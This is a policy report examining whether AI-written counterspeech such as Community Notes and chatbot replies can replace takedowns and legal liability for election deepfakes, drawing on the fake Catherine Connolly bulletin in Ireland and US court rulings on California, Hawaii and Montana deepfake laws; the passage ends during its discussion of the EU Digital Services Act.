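# Can AI-generated counterspeech replace takedowns for synthetic disinformation?

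## What counterspeech, takedown and liability mean here

Counterspeech means answering false or harmful speech with more speech and leaving the original up. The main alternatives are takedown, which removes the speech, and liability, which holds someone legally responsible for it. Language models make convincing fakes easy to produce, but they can also write corrections, answer questions and argue with believers on a scale that no staff of human fact-checkers could match. Courts, companies and researchers disagree about whether these responses can make up for the fakes well enough for platforms and governments to leave the fakes up.

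### A fake bulletin three days before a vote

Late on Tuesday 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account named "RTÉ News AI" posted a video in the format of the evening news on RTÉ, the national broadcaster, according to EDMO Ireland, the Irish hub of an EU network that monitors disinformation. A synthetic newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly, the leader in the polls, had left the race, and a synthetic Connolly confirmed it. A synthetic political correspondent then said that the election would not take place and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would win automatically. The video drew almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares in the almost 12 hours before Facebook's owner, Meta, removed the account, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025).

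The remedy Irish voters got was a takedown, which stopped new views on Facebook but did nothing for people who had already watched the video. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake': Condemnation of AI video falsely showing Catherine Connolly ending campaign* reported that the video had also reached X. RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'* reported that Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, later told a parliamentary committee that the commission caught the video "within minutes". That can be true even though the takedown took 12 hours, because spotting a video and getting it off a platform are separate steps.

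Liability could have protected this election only by deterring the video's maker beforehand, because any prosecution or lawsuit would have come long after polling day. Irish law offered little deterrence. In the Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake 'highlights gap in law'* (2025), the intellectual property lawyer Jane Bourke called meaningful legal action over such videos "a challenge" under the law as it stood.

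Counterspeech would have left the video up and told its viewers that Connolly was still running and that polls would open on Friday. Connolly did respond, as Osborne reported in *Deepfake AI video 'disgraceful attempt to mislead voters', Connolly says*. A language model could have drafted a correction in seconds. Showing it to the video's viewers would have been harder, because Meta shows user-written notes only in countries where it has fully launched them, and Ireland was not one.

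Connolly won anyway. It is unclear how many people the video fooled, but RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* reports that some commenters seemed to believe it and others did not.

### Synthetic disinformation and its neighbours

Synthetic disinformation is AI-made or AI-altered text, image, audio or video that someone spreads to deceive. A deepfake is narrower in that it must be image, audio or video showing a real person saying or doing something they did not. The Connolly bulletin was both, but a fabricated news article from a language model is only synthetic disinformation.

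The words "in order to deceive" separate disinformation from honest error. *Threat and Remedy* (Rieger and Haim, 2026) follows a common scheme in which misinformation is false content that people share without meaning to deceive, and disinformation adds the intent. The same video can therefore be either, depending on who shares it and why. Barry Scannell, a lawyer who sits on the Irish government's AI advisory council, wrote that he checked other news sites before thinking to look at which page the Connolly video came from. Someone who skipped those checks and passed the video to a relative would have spread misinformation, while the maker of the same video spread disinformation. A platform can remove or correct both posts without asking what each person intended, but a court has to ask when it decides whom to punish.

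Satire makes false claims that its audience is meant to recognise as false. *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025), a study by ISD, a research group on extremism and disinformation, describes a satirical AI-made video in which Connolly and Humphreys ride donkeys while a jockey in "spoil the vote" colours overtakes them. A defender of the "RTÉ News AI" account might argue that the "AI" in its name counted as disclosure. Liz Carolan, who writes a newsletter on democracy and technology, told RTÉ that a quick look at the page was enough to rule satire out. That seems right, given how closely the bulletin copied a real one. Other cases will be less clear, and mistakenly taking satire down does more harm than mistakenly correcting it, which spoils the joke but leaves it online.

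The reverse problem is real footage that someone falsely calls fake. Suppose Connolly really had withdrawn on camera and a supporter had dismissed the clip as a deepfake. The benefit of dismissing real evidence this way is called the liar's dividend. A rule against deepfakes doesn't apply to real footage, but speech that shows where the footage came from helps.

### The three remedies

A takedown is the removal of a post by a platform, by its own choice or because the law requires it. The two routes give very different results. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) reports that EDMO Ireland flagged 177 items to five platforms around the presidential election, through a channel for urgent reports. The platforms removed or geographically blocked all 49 items that broke Irish law, which were mainly photographs of ballot papers. They acted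 on only 13 of the 85 items of election disinformation, which the researchers had to report as breaches of the platforms' own rules.

Platforms acted on 13 of the 26 AI-generated election items reported to them. Seven of those actions were labels that YouTube added to videos it left up, so at most six were removals. Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn acted on none of the seven AI-generated items that the team reported to them. Any substitute for takedowns has to be measured against this partial enforcement. ISD also found that only 4% of the 172 misleading posts it analysed carried any platform-supplied context, such as a note, a fact-check or an election banner.

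A bare "altered or synthetic" label is a minimal form of counterspeech, since it adds context without removing anything. A voter could not have learned from it whether Connolly was still a candidate. Downranking a post is neither takedown nor counterspeech, because the post stays up but fewer people see it.

Liability means legal responsibility, civil or criminal, and it can fall on the maker of a fake, the person who shares it, the platform that carries it or the company whose tool produced it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections across their whole service, but it does not regulate individual posts, as O'Brien and Culloty explain. Jeremy Godfrey, who chairs the Irish media regulator, therefore told the same parliamentary committee that the regulator's role was to find out whether the platforms had acted appropriately, not to ask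 for the Connolly video to be taken down. Liability can also lead to more takedowns, because a platform that fears legal consequences has a reason to remove more.

In this report, counterspeech means speech that answers false or harmful speech by correcting, contextualising or rebutting it, while leaving the original up. US lawyers trace the idea to a 1927 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis, but there is no settled definition. The Future of Free Speech's *About Counterspeech* lists several, including one from the Dangerous Speech Project, an American research group, that requires a "direct response". Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, also counts general education against harmful ideas. The narrower definition fits better here because only a reply to a specific piece of content could replace removing it. Under that definition, Connolly's statement about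 the video was counterspeech. The Electoral Commission's advice that voters ask "Who is telling me this?" was useful but did not qualify, because it was not a response to the video.

Much of the research on counterspeech concerns hate speech, and not all of it carries over to synthetic disinformation. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) lists the perpetrator, the target and bystanders as possible recipients of counterspeech. A reply to a hateful post may aim to change its author's mind. The maker of a deepfake already knows it is false, so a correction is mostly for bystanders, especially voters who have just watched it.

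### Four forms of AI counterspeech

AI counterspeech is counterspeech that a language model drafts or delivers, with or without human approval. For example, The Future of Free Speech has described an app that drafts a reply to a hateful post in the user's own voice and leaves the user in charge, whereas a public chatbot answers without a person reviewing the reply first. Four forms matter for synthetic disinformation.

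A note on a post starts when someone notices the post, which may be a volunteer or a program. On X the system is called Community Notes, and users write and rate short corrections. An AI note writer is a program that can propose these notes, which human raters then accept or reject. X publishes a note, meaning it shows the note to everyone, only once enough raters who usually disagree have found it helpful. From then on, anyone who sees the post can see the note, whether or not they had doubts. People who saw the post earlier mostly miss the correction, although Meta, which runs a similar system, notifies some of those who had reposted it or commented on it.

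A chatbot's counterspeech starts with a reader who doubts a video and asks whether it is real, either in a private chat, where only that person sees the reply, or in public under the post, where other readers may see it too. This form reaches people who are already suspicious and misses everyone else. The chatbot can also spread the falsehood further. During the Irish campaign, a false claim tied Connolly to a state property agency because a former board member had the same name as her husband. ISD found that Grok, the chatbot built into X, repeated the claim without clearing up the mistaken identity.

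Automated replies in a thread appear without anyone asking for them. An organisation such as a campaign, a charity or an election authority runs a program that finds posts making a given claim and answers underneath them. The person who posted the claim and readers who open the discussion see the reply, but people who watch the video in a feed and scroll on do not. Rieger and Haim describe a field experiment with such replies on 2,664 Twitter/X users. Replies that a language model tailored to each hateful post did not reduce later hate speech and sometimes increased it, while generic warnings written by people did reduce it. The experiment measured what people did after posting hate speech, so it provides little evidence about what bystanders conclude from a fake news bulletin.

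One-to-one conversation is the most intensive form of counterspeech and has the smallest audience. A person who holds a false belief explains why to a language model, which responds to those reasons over several turns. In *The Role of AI in Counterspeech*, Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues (2026) treat this as AI acting as a counterspeaker itself, not only helping human ones. Researchers and organisations can invite people in, and anyone can open a chat, but only the participant sees the exchange. Believers have to agree to take part, and a voter who is sure the election has been called off has little reason to.

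### Three senses of "substitute"

People who say counterspeech can replace takedowns may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

In the legal sense, counterspeech is a less restrictive alternative, meaning a way to achieve the government's aim that burdens speech less. When US courts apply their strictest First Amendment test, the existence of such an alternative can defeat a law. A judge who accepts this argument strikes the law down, whether or not anyone writes a correction. The argument limits only governments, so it had no bearing on Meta's decision to remove the "RTÉ News AI" account under its own rules.

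In the functional sense, counterspeech is a substitute for removal if it prevents as much harm. That depends on when each remedy arrives and how much belief survives a correction. In an invented example, a fake video misleads one viewer in five. If the platform removes it after 30,000 views, 6,000 people are misled. If a note appears after 5,000 views instead, and another 100,000 people see the video with the note attached, the result depends on how well the note works. If the note cuts the share misled by nine tenths, 3,000 people are misled in total, half as many as with removal. If it only halves the share, the total is 11,000, much worse than removal. The example leaves out copies on other platforms, which weaken both remedies.

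In the institutional sense, a platform or a state adopts counterspeech and gives up other tools. Meta did this in the United States, where it ended its third-party fact-checking programme on 7 April 2025 and began to show notes written and rated by users, as Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025) records. Meta expected the notes to be less biased than expert fact-checking and, in time, to operate at greater scale. It had often reduced the distribution of posts that failed a fact-check, but it does not apply this penalty to posts with notes.

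Meta replaced fact-check labels with Community Notes. Both are counterspeech, but Meta also downranked posts that fact-checkers had labeled, and it doesn't downrank posts for having notes. People often describe this change as giving up takedowns, but Meta still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm and content likely to interfere with political processes. On its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, Meta answers "No" to the question of whether notes replace content moderation.

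Meta says that Community Notes label twice as many US posts a day as fact-checkers did, and that more than 200 million people in the country saw a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026) quotes the company's figures in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, but doubts that they show success. The notes also seem to appear mostly on different posts from the ones fact-checkers check. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked at the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found a note on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its programme is young. Fact-checkers choose which posts to check, so the low overlap does not prove that notes miss most falsehoods.

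Meta has since begun testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, where it plans to move away from fact-checkers once it is confident in the system. The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta set up to review its content decisions, urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checkers, partly because notes often rely on their work.

This report next sets out three positions on whether AI counterspeech can replace removal and liability, each in its strongest form. It then covers the evidence on timing, belief, audiences, accuracy and legitimacy.

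## The case for answering fakes with more speech

American defenders of counterspeech usually start from *Whitney v. California* (1927), which brought the idea into First Amendment law, as Calvert (2026) notes in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*. Anita Whitney had helped to organise a Communist party in California, and the Supreme Court upheld her conviction under a state law against advocating violent political change. Justice Louis Brandeis agreed with the result but wrote separately about when a government may silence dangerous speech. If there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion and education, he wrote, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence ..."

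The rule therefore depends on whether there is time to reply. The revolution that Whitney's party hoped for was years away, if it was coming at all, and its opponents had plenty of time to argue against it. A fake news bulletin three days before a vote is much closer to what Brandeis called an emergency.

The Supreme Court dealt with lies more directly in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, who sat on a water district board in California, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, which was a federal crime. Six of the nine justices voted to strike the law down, in two separate opinions. Four of them wrote that speech does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false, and that "the remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true." Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for himself and one other justice, added that in politics "more accurate information will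 normally counteract the lie." Even Justice Samuel Alito, who would have upheld the law, wrote that on some subjects "it is perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth."

*Alvarez* left fraud and defamation open to punishment. It was also an easy case for counterspeech, because anyone could check the claim to a Medal of Honor against the list of recipients, and nobody had to make an urgent decision based on it.

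### How a court tests a law against deepfakes

A US court first asks whether a law restricts speech because of its content (its topic or message), as a ban on deceptive videos about candidates does, unlike a ban on loudspeakers after midnight. The court then asks whether the law covers only the few kinds of speech the First Amendment has traditionally left unprotected, such as fraud and defamation. If the law goes further, the court presumes it invalid and applies strict scrutiny.

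Under strict scrutiny, the state must prove that it has a compelling interest, meaning a goal important enough to justify restricting speech, and that the law is the least restrictive means of achieving it. Counterspeech matters to the second requirement because the law's challengers can propose it as a less restrictive alternative, and the state must then show that it would not achieve the goal. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court referred to "available, effective alternatives", so an alternative that plainly cannot work does not count.

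Suppose a state bans deceptive AI videos of candidates for 120 days before an election, and someone challenging the ban argues that the state could publish corrections instead. The state must prove that corrections would fail. If it offers only a guess, it loses, even if the guess is correct.

### The argument in six premises

The general argument that AI counterspeech can replace removal and liability needs more than this legal test. It has six premises:

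1. Speech can expose the falsehood. Someone can establish that the video is fake and explain this to its viewers.
2. There is time. The answer arrives before people act on the fake, for instance by staying at home on polling day.
3. The answer reaches the people whom the fake deceived.
4. Those people revise their beliefs when they see it.
5. AI supplies answers cheaply enough to keep up with the fakes.
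6. Censors make mistakes or abuse their power, so removing or punishing falsehoods also suppresses speech that deserves protection.

The conclusion is that platforms and governments should answer fakes and leave them up.

The argument fails if any of the first four premises is false. For example, an accurate, prompt correction does nothing for deceived voters who never see it. Premise 5 extends these premises from one fake to thousands. Premise 6 affects how much failure to accept. Someone who thinks censors rarely make mistakes will want counterspeech to work almost as well as removal, while someone who fears censors will accept a much lower success rate.

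Later sections test premises 2 to 5, which are empirical, and the empirical part of premise 1, which is whether AI fact-checkers can tell fakes from real footage. Premise 6 is partly empirical, since researchers can count wrongful removals, but it also depends on a judgement about who should decide what is true.

*Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) gives an unusually full defence of the position. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, and TechFreedom, a technology think tank, filed it with a federal appeals court in a dispute over AB 2655, a California law that ordered large platforms to remove deceptive deepfakes of politicians. The trial court had found that federal law overrides AB 2655. On premise 2, FIRE and TechFreedom argue that if the internet spreads falsehoods farther and faster, it must do the same for corrections. This supports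 the claim that an answer can come quickly, but it gives less support to premise 3, because a correction can travel as fast as a fake and still reach different people.

The brief also concedes that a last-minute smear is harder to answer, and uses this point against the California law, which applied for 120 days before an election. It argues that a candidate with four months to reply does not need the state to remove the fake. This is a good argument against a long ban, but it largely would not apply to a ban covering only the last few days before a vote.

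FIRE and TechFreedom also argue that the danger is small. They cite reviews of recent elections, including one of 78 election deepfakes, as showing no meaningful effect on US results. If that is right, counterspeech has less harm to prevent. But a fake can harm voters without changing the result. Anyone who stayed at home because of the Connolly bulletin lost their vote, even though Connolly won.

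Their best evidence for premise 6 concerns true speech. In March 2026 Senate Republicans released an advertisement in which a deepfake of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate, spoke words Talarico had written. FIRE and TechFreedom argue that AB 2655 would require platforms to remove videos like this because the candidate never spoke the words on camera. They add that platforms would have reason to remove even obscure posts in case one later went viral.

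### California: *Kohls v. Bonta*

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan", published a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which an imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video on X, where his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote on X that manipulating a voice this way "should be illegal". On 17 September Newsom signed two bills on deceptive election media, and Kohls sued the same day.

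Kohls challenged AB 2839, which made people liable for what they distributed, whereas AB 2655 required platforms to remove certain content. AB 2839 barred anyone from knowingly and maliciously distributing altered media that looked authentic and was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It applied for 120 days before an election, and anyone who received such media could sue. Parody was exempt only if it carried a label at least as large as the biggest text in the video.

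In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of the law while the case continued. He quoted Brandeis's sentence, including the condition about time, but did not discuss whether voters would have time to hear an answer to a fake released late in the 120 days. The order relied on legal precedent and cited no evidence about how well corrections work.

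In the final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta*, issued on 29 August 2025, Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting its elections. He cited the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary and urged people not to vote, as well as research suggesting that deepfakes can confuse voters into staying at home.

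Mendez still struck down the law because he found that California had not used the least restrictive means. Candidates could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. The state could have written a narrower law, such as one that covered only false statements about when, where and how to vote, or one that let only the candidates actually harmed sue. It could also have encouraged fact-checking and counterspeech.

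The experts disagreed about that last option. California's expert said that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counteract them. The plaintiffs' expert, Ayers, replied that Community Notes and Grok were already "scalable solutions being adopted". Mendez accepted this and concluded that California had offered "no substantial evidence" that less restrictive means would not work. Citing the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *McCullen v. Coakley*, Mendez added that a state must show that the alternatives would fail, not just that its own method is easier.

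Ayers's evidence bears mainly on premise 5. A tool can be scalable and widely used but still respond too late or leave beliefs unchanged, the problems California's expert had raised. Mendez also described both tools as crowdsourced, but only Community Notes is. Grok's accuracy is a separate question. Neither tool could have answered the robocalls that Mendez used to show the danger, because those came by telephone.

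The result did not depend on these tools, because the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California relied on a precedent under which a state's failure to use its existing laws is enough to invalidate a new one. The court also found that AB 2839 was unconstitutionally vague and discriminated by viewpoint, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. Mendez also objected to the compulsory label, writing that it "would kill the joke" and that a speaker forced to carry the state's message is not speaking freely. A Community Note avoids this objection because other people write it. The final order protects only Kohls and the other two plaintiffs, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, from enforcement of the law.

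*Babylon Bee 1, California 0* (Lyons, 2025) highlights the court's approval of Community Notes and Grok and argues that policymakers should look to private, speech-based tools. This argument goes beyond what the state failed to prove in the case to which remedy policymakers should choose.

### Hawaii: *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*

Hawaii's Act 191 went further than AB 2839 because it made distribution a crime. It covered anyone who distributed realistic altered media about a candidate or ballot issue in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. It applied from February of each election year until the general election. A first offence was normally a petty misdemeanour, and a prominent disclaimer protected distributors, as in California.

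The Babylon Bee challenged this law too, together with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics. O'Brien wanted to share an AI-made image of Donald Trump endorsing the state's Democratic governor, Josh Green, and another of Green holding a sign that read "Free speech is cancelled". She told the court that she would rather not post them than add a disclaimer or risk prosecution. Prosecutors had not charged anyone in the case, but the law was already discouraging political jokes, which is the harm described in premise 6.

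In *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, decided in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii on 30 January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park also accepted that the state had a compelling interest. The plaintiffs argued that other methods would be as effective as the ban. Hawaii conceded that less restrictive methods existed but said they would be "far less effective". The legislative record did not show that lawmakers had considered any of them.

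Hawaii's expert argued, much as California's did, that deepfakes are realistic and "sticky" and can spread too fast for counterspeech to work afterwards. The plaintiffs' expert, Lucas, replied that written misinformation is also convincing, sticky and fast, so deepfakes are not unusual. This weakens the case for singling out deepfakes but does not show that counterspeech works against either. Lucas also cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced engagement with misinformation and slowed its spread. These studies are evidence that counterspeech can help, but a drop in sharing after a note appears does not show what earlier viewers now believe.

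Park wrote that "despite the competing evidence", targeted counterspeech "appears to be a viable, less restrictive alternative", but said little about why Lucas's evidence should prevail. Park decided the case at summary judgment, when a judge may rule without a trial if the parties have no genuine dispute about the important facts. As Park explained in the order, a judge does not weigh the evidence at this stage. The two experts' disagreement about whether counterspeech works looks like a factual dispute, and a trial would have let lawyers question both. In Park's defence, both sides had said that no trial was needed, and Hawaii carried the burden of proof.

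The court also relied on Hawaii's own expert, who agreed that media literacy helps people spot deepfakes and objected mainly that teaching it would take more resources than a ban. The court found that the state had given no evidence that its existing laws were inadequate. One of them, an election fraud statute, already bars people from knowingly publishing false information about a candidate's withdrawal or about the time and place of voting.

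That statute describes the Connolly bulletin almost exactly. The plaintiffs themselves offered it as a less restrictive alternative, arguing that narrow liability and counterspeech together made a broad ban unnecessary. Mendez made a similar suggestion in California. Neither ruling supports the stronger claim that counterspeech can replace liability altogether.

Hawaii settled in May 2026 and paid more than $118,000 in attorneys' fees, according to *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a page by ADF, the legal group that represented the plaintiffs.

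### Montana's campaign mailers

A third federal court ruled against a deepfake law in September 2026. Accountability in State Government, a political committee in Montana, had sent voters mailers with AI-altered pictures of state legislators. Some showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges, to symbolise legislation they had supported, and another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills from a petrol pump. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents the committee and its treasurer, the former legislator Dan Bartel, describes the pictures in *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026).

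Montana's law restricted AI-altered campaign material in the 60 days before voting begins. Its sponsor, Senator Janet Ellis, defended it as a labelling rule. "It doesn't prohibit that from going up," she said, as quoted in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*. Three candidates complained about Bartel's mailers to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who opened an investigation. In August, the commissioner accepted that the mailers were satire and promised to dismiss the complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. That was almost four months after a letter of 29 April told Bartel about the investigation. Defenders of counterspeech can fairly cite this as an example of a censor making a mistake, and of how long a speaker may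 wait for officials to correct it.

The lawsuit continued despite the promise, and on 16 September Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement while the case goes on. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a summary by a site that tracks lawsuits against state AI laws, reports that Watters found that protecting elections was a compelling interest but that the state had not tailored its law narrowly enough, the same pattern as in the other two cases. The injunction protects only Bartel and the committee, because a recent Supreme Court decision, *Trump v. CASA*, limits federal judges' power to grant relief beyond the parties to a case. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reported that it left them free to run the advertisements they had planned for the general election.

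The printed leaflet is a problem for the case for AI counterspeech because nobody can attach a Community Note to it. A suspicious voter could photograph the leaflet and ask a chatbot about it, but to reach everyone else the candidates would have needed their own mailers or advertisements, at ordinary campaign prices.

### What a finding of "viable" proves

The plaintiffs in Hawaii claimed that the alternatives would be as effective as the ban. Park's finding that counterspeech appeared "viable" is a weaker claim, because a judge could reasonably call corrections viable even if they prevented six deceptions in ten and a ban prevented nine.

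The burden of proof further limits what the rulings show about counterspeech. Mendez found that California had not shown that the alternatives would fail, but the law did not require anyone to show that they would succeed. For the same reason, the rulings are not evidence that counterspeech works badly. Both judges relied on written expert statements and neither held a trial, so the rulings add little to the studies that the experts cited.

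Defenders reply that equal performance is the wrong test. They quote *NIFLA v. Becerra*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision which held that the state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency". Park used that line to answer Hawaii's complaint about the cost of media literacy, and it works well there because a government cannot silence people to save money. But Hawaii objected to counterspeech because it comes too late to work, which is a question of effectiveness. If a state proved that, it would have the stronger case under *McCullen*.

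A better reply is that wrongly upholding a speech law does more harm than wrongly striking one down. If a bad law stands, people like O'Brien stay silent, and officials gain a power they can use against their critics. The state has other options after losing a law it should have kept, since it can still prosecute election fraud, publish corrections, and pass a narrower law backed by better evidence. On this view, judges should put the burden on the state even though some harmful fakes will stay up. I think this is a sound reason for courts to rule as they did.

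It carries less weight when a platform removes a fake under its own rules, because no official is punishing anyone. The case for leaving the fake up then depends on premises 1 to 5 and on how often platforms remove the wrong posts. EDMO Ireland's figures show the opposite mistake, since platforms failed to act on most of the election disinformation it reported. The figures cannot show how much legitimate speech the platforms took down, because the researchers reported only posts they thought broke the rules.

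## The case for removal and liability

EPIC, a privacy group that is wary of speech laws, made the fullest defence of California's AB 2839 in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, filed in Judge Mendez's court in April 2025. EPIC had been a plaintiff in *Ashcroft v. ACLU*, the case that free-speech lawyers cite when they demand proof that no less restrictive alternative would work. It accepts that more speech is the usual remedy for a lie, but argues that this remedy fails against some fakes and that a state may punish people who knowingly spread them.

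### Why an answer may fail

There is no record of everything a candidate has ever said comparable to the list of medal recipients in *Alvarez*, and EPIC argues that compiling one would be technically impossible and legally suspect. Viewers therefore have to judge the video itself. EPIC cites a 2021 experiment by Köbis and colleagues, who found that people could not reliably spot deepfakes but thought they could. *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, cites the state's expert, also named Alvarez, who says that people can use free tools to make realistic fakes in seconds and can aim those fakes at chosen audiences.

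Viewers therefore need outside help, which is sometimes easy to give. Connolly could say at once that the campaign was still running, and RTÉ could say that it had never broadcast the bulletin. A fake recording of a private conversation is much harder to answer, because the candidate would deny it whether it was real or not. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who coined the term "liar's dividend", argued in *Deep Fakes* (2019) that false denials of real recordings become more believable as the public learns about deepfakes, which makes them harder to tell from honest denials.

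The second argument is about speed. In *Abrams v. United States* (1919), the case that brought the marketplace of ideas into American law, the defendants distributed about 5,000 leaflets, some by throwing them from a window. EPIC contrasts this with a Russian-made video from October 2024 that falsely showed someone destroying ballots in Pennsylvania. One post of the video drew hundreds of thousands of views within hours. EPIC also cites a 2018 study of Twitter by Vosoughi and colleagues, in which false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones and reached 1,500 people six times faster.

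That study compared false news with true news, not fakes with their corrections, and its data predate Community Notes. A published note appears under the post itself, so it does not have to spread separately, but many people may already have seen the post by the time raters approve the note. The study is better evidence against separate replies than against notes, and so is *What If More Speech Is No Longer the Solution?* (2018) by the communications scholar Philip Napoli, which EPIC also uses. Napoli argued that counterspeech is less likely to work now than in Brandeis's day, partly because fake news costs far less to produce than reporting, and partly because recommendation algorithms can keep an answer away from the people who saw the lie.

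Counterspeech also leaves the injured person to correct the record. A presidential candidate has press officers to do this, but a city clerk shown throwing away ballots in a deepfake does not. A language model can write the clerk's reply, but it cannot give the clerk an audience, and the reply has to repeat the accusation. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court acknowledged that false statements of fact cause reputational damage that "cannot easily be repaired by counterspeech". The court still ruled for the magazine, because no reasonable reader would have taken its parody as fact.

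Finally, a correction carries no penalty for the maker of a fake. Suppose a fake is worth $10,000 to its maker, and the chance that a court will penalize the maker is one in fifty. Only a penalty above $500,000 would make the fake unprofitable on average. A correction can discourage the maker only by making the fake useless, and it has to do that almost every time because another attempt is nearly free.

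Supporters of liability add that American law already punishes many similar lies. EPIC argues that a video in which a fake election official gives the wrong polling date resembles the crime of impersonating an official, and that an invented endorsement resembles the misuse of someone's name or likeness, for which people can already sue. Few scholars on this side want to ban deepfakes outright. Chesney and Citron rejected a flat ban because much digital manipulation is harmless or valuable. Richard Hasen, an election law scholar, argued in *Cheap Speech* (2022) for labeling synthetic media and banning false statements about when, where and how to vote. Mendez named such a ban as a law California could have written.

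### California's duty on platforms

A law can put the duty on the person who spreads a fake, as AB 2839 did and Minnesota's law has since 2023. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without their consent in the 90 days before an election if the spreader knows or should know it is fake and the law's other conditions are met. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, left the law in force while a lawsuit continues. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court did so because the state legislator who wanted the law blocked had waited 16 months to ask. The decision therefore does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

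Prosecuting spreaders one at a time is slow, and many are anonymous. California's AB 2655 therefore regulated platforms with at least a million users in the state. The *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) describes how the law worked. A platform had to give Californians an easy way to report deceptive media about candidates and election officials, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove a qualifying post within 72 hours if it appeared in the 120 days before an election. It also had to find and remove copies. Outside those 120 days, it had to label the post instead. A candidate who disagreed with the platform's decision could ask a court to order removal, as could state and local prosecutors.

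Mendez struck the law down in August 2025 without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. Mendez relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars states from holding an online service liable as the publisher of what its users post. That protection applies when the defendant is an online service, the content comes from someone else, and the claim treats the service as a publisher. The first two conditions were not in dispute. On the third, Mendez reasoned that deciding whether to take down a post is what publishers do, that adding a label is similar to editing, and that the reporting duty existed only to serve the removal and labeling duties. Mendez also found that the reporting duty conflicted with another part of Section 230, which protects services that give users tools for restricting objectionable material.

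On appeal, California argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because they must remove any post that meets its definition, which leaves them no editorial choice. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids taking that choice away. California also argues that platforms have only a duty to obey a statute. X Corp. answers that every state law could be described that way, which would leave Section 230 with no effect. X Corp.'s answer seems the stronger argument. The same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has let people sue a platform for breaking its own promise to remove something, but AB 2655 involved no promise.

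California asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate AB 2655 in January 2026 (No. 25-6138), as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports. The law's opponents answered in March, and the court had not ruled by the end of that month. The Babylon Bee and others also ask the court to find that the law violates the First Amendment, and the Liberty Justice Center (2026), a libertarian law firm, argues in their support that counterspeech still works. If the Ninth Circuit affirms on Section 230 alone, states could not impose this duty but Congress still could, and the ruling would not settle whether removal protects voters better than corrections.

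### Removal on notice

Congress has already done this for one kind of deepfake. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, of identifiable people without their consent. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. The Act would not have helped Connolly, because it does not cover election fakes.

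The European Union's Digital Services Act covers any illegal content. A host is not liable for material it does not know about, but a sufficiently precise notice gives it that knowledge, and it must then act quickly or risk liability. The host must also tell the poster why the material came down, and all but the smallest platforms must offer an appeal. National law mostly decides what is illegal, and ordinary political lies usually are not. This largely explains why platforms in Ireland acted on every item that broke Irish law but on few that were merely false. The European Commission can fine very large platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned paid verification badges, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not a failure to remove anything.

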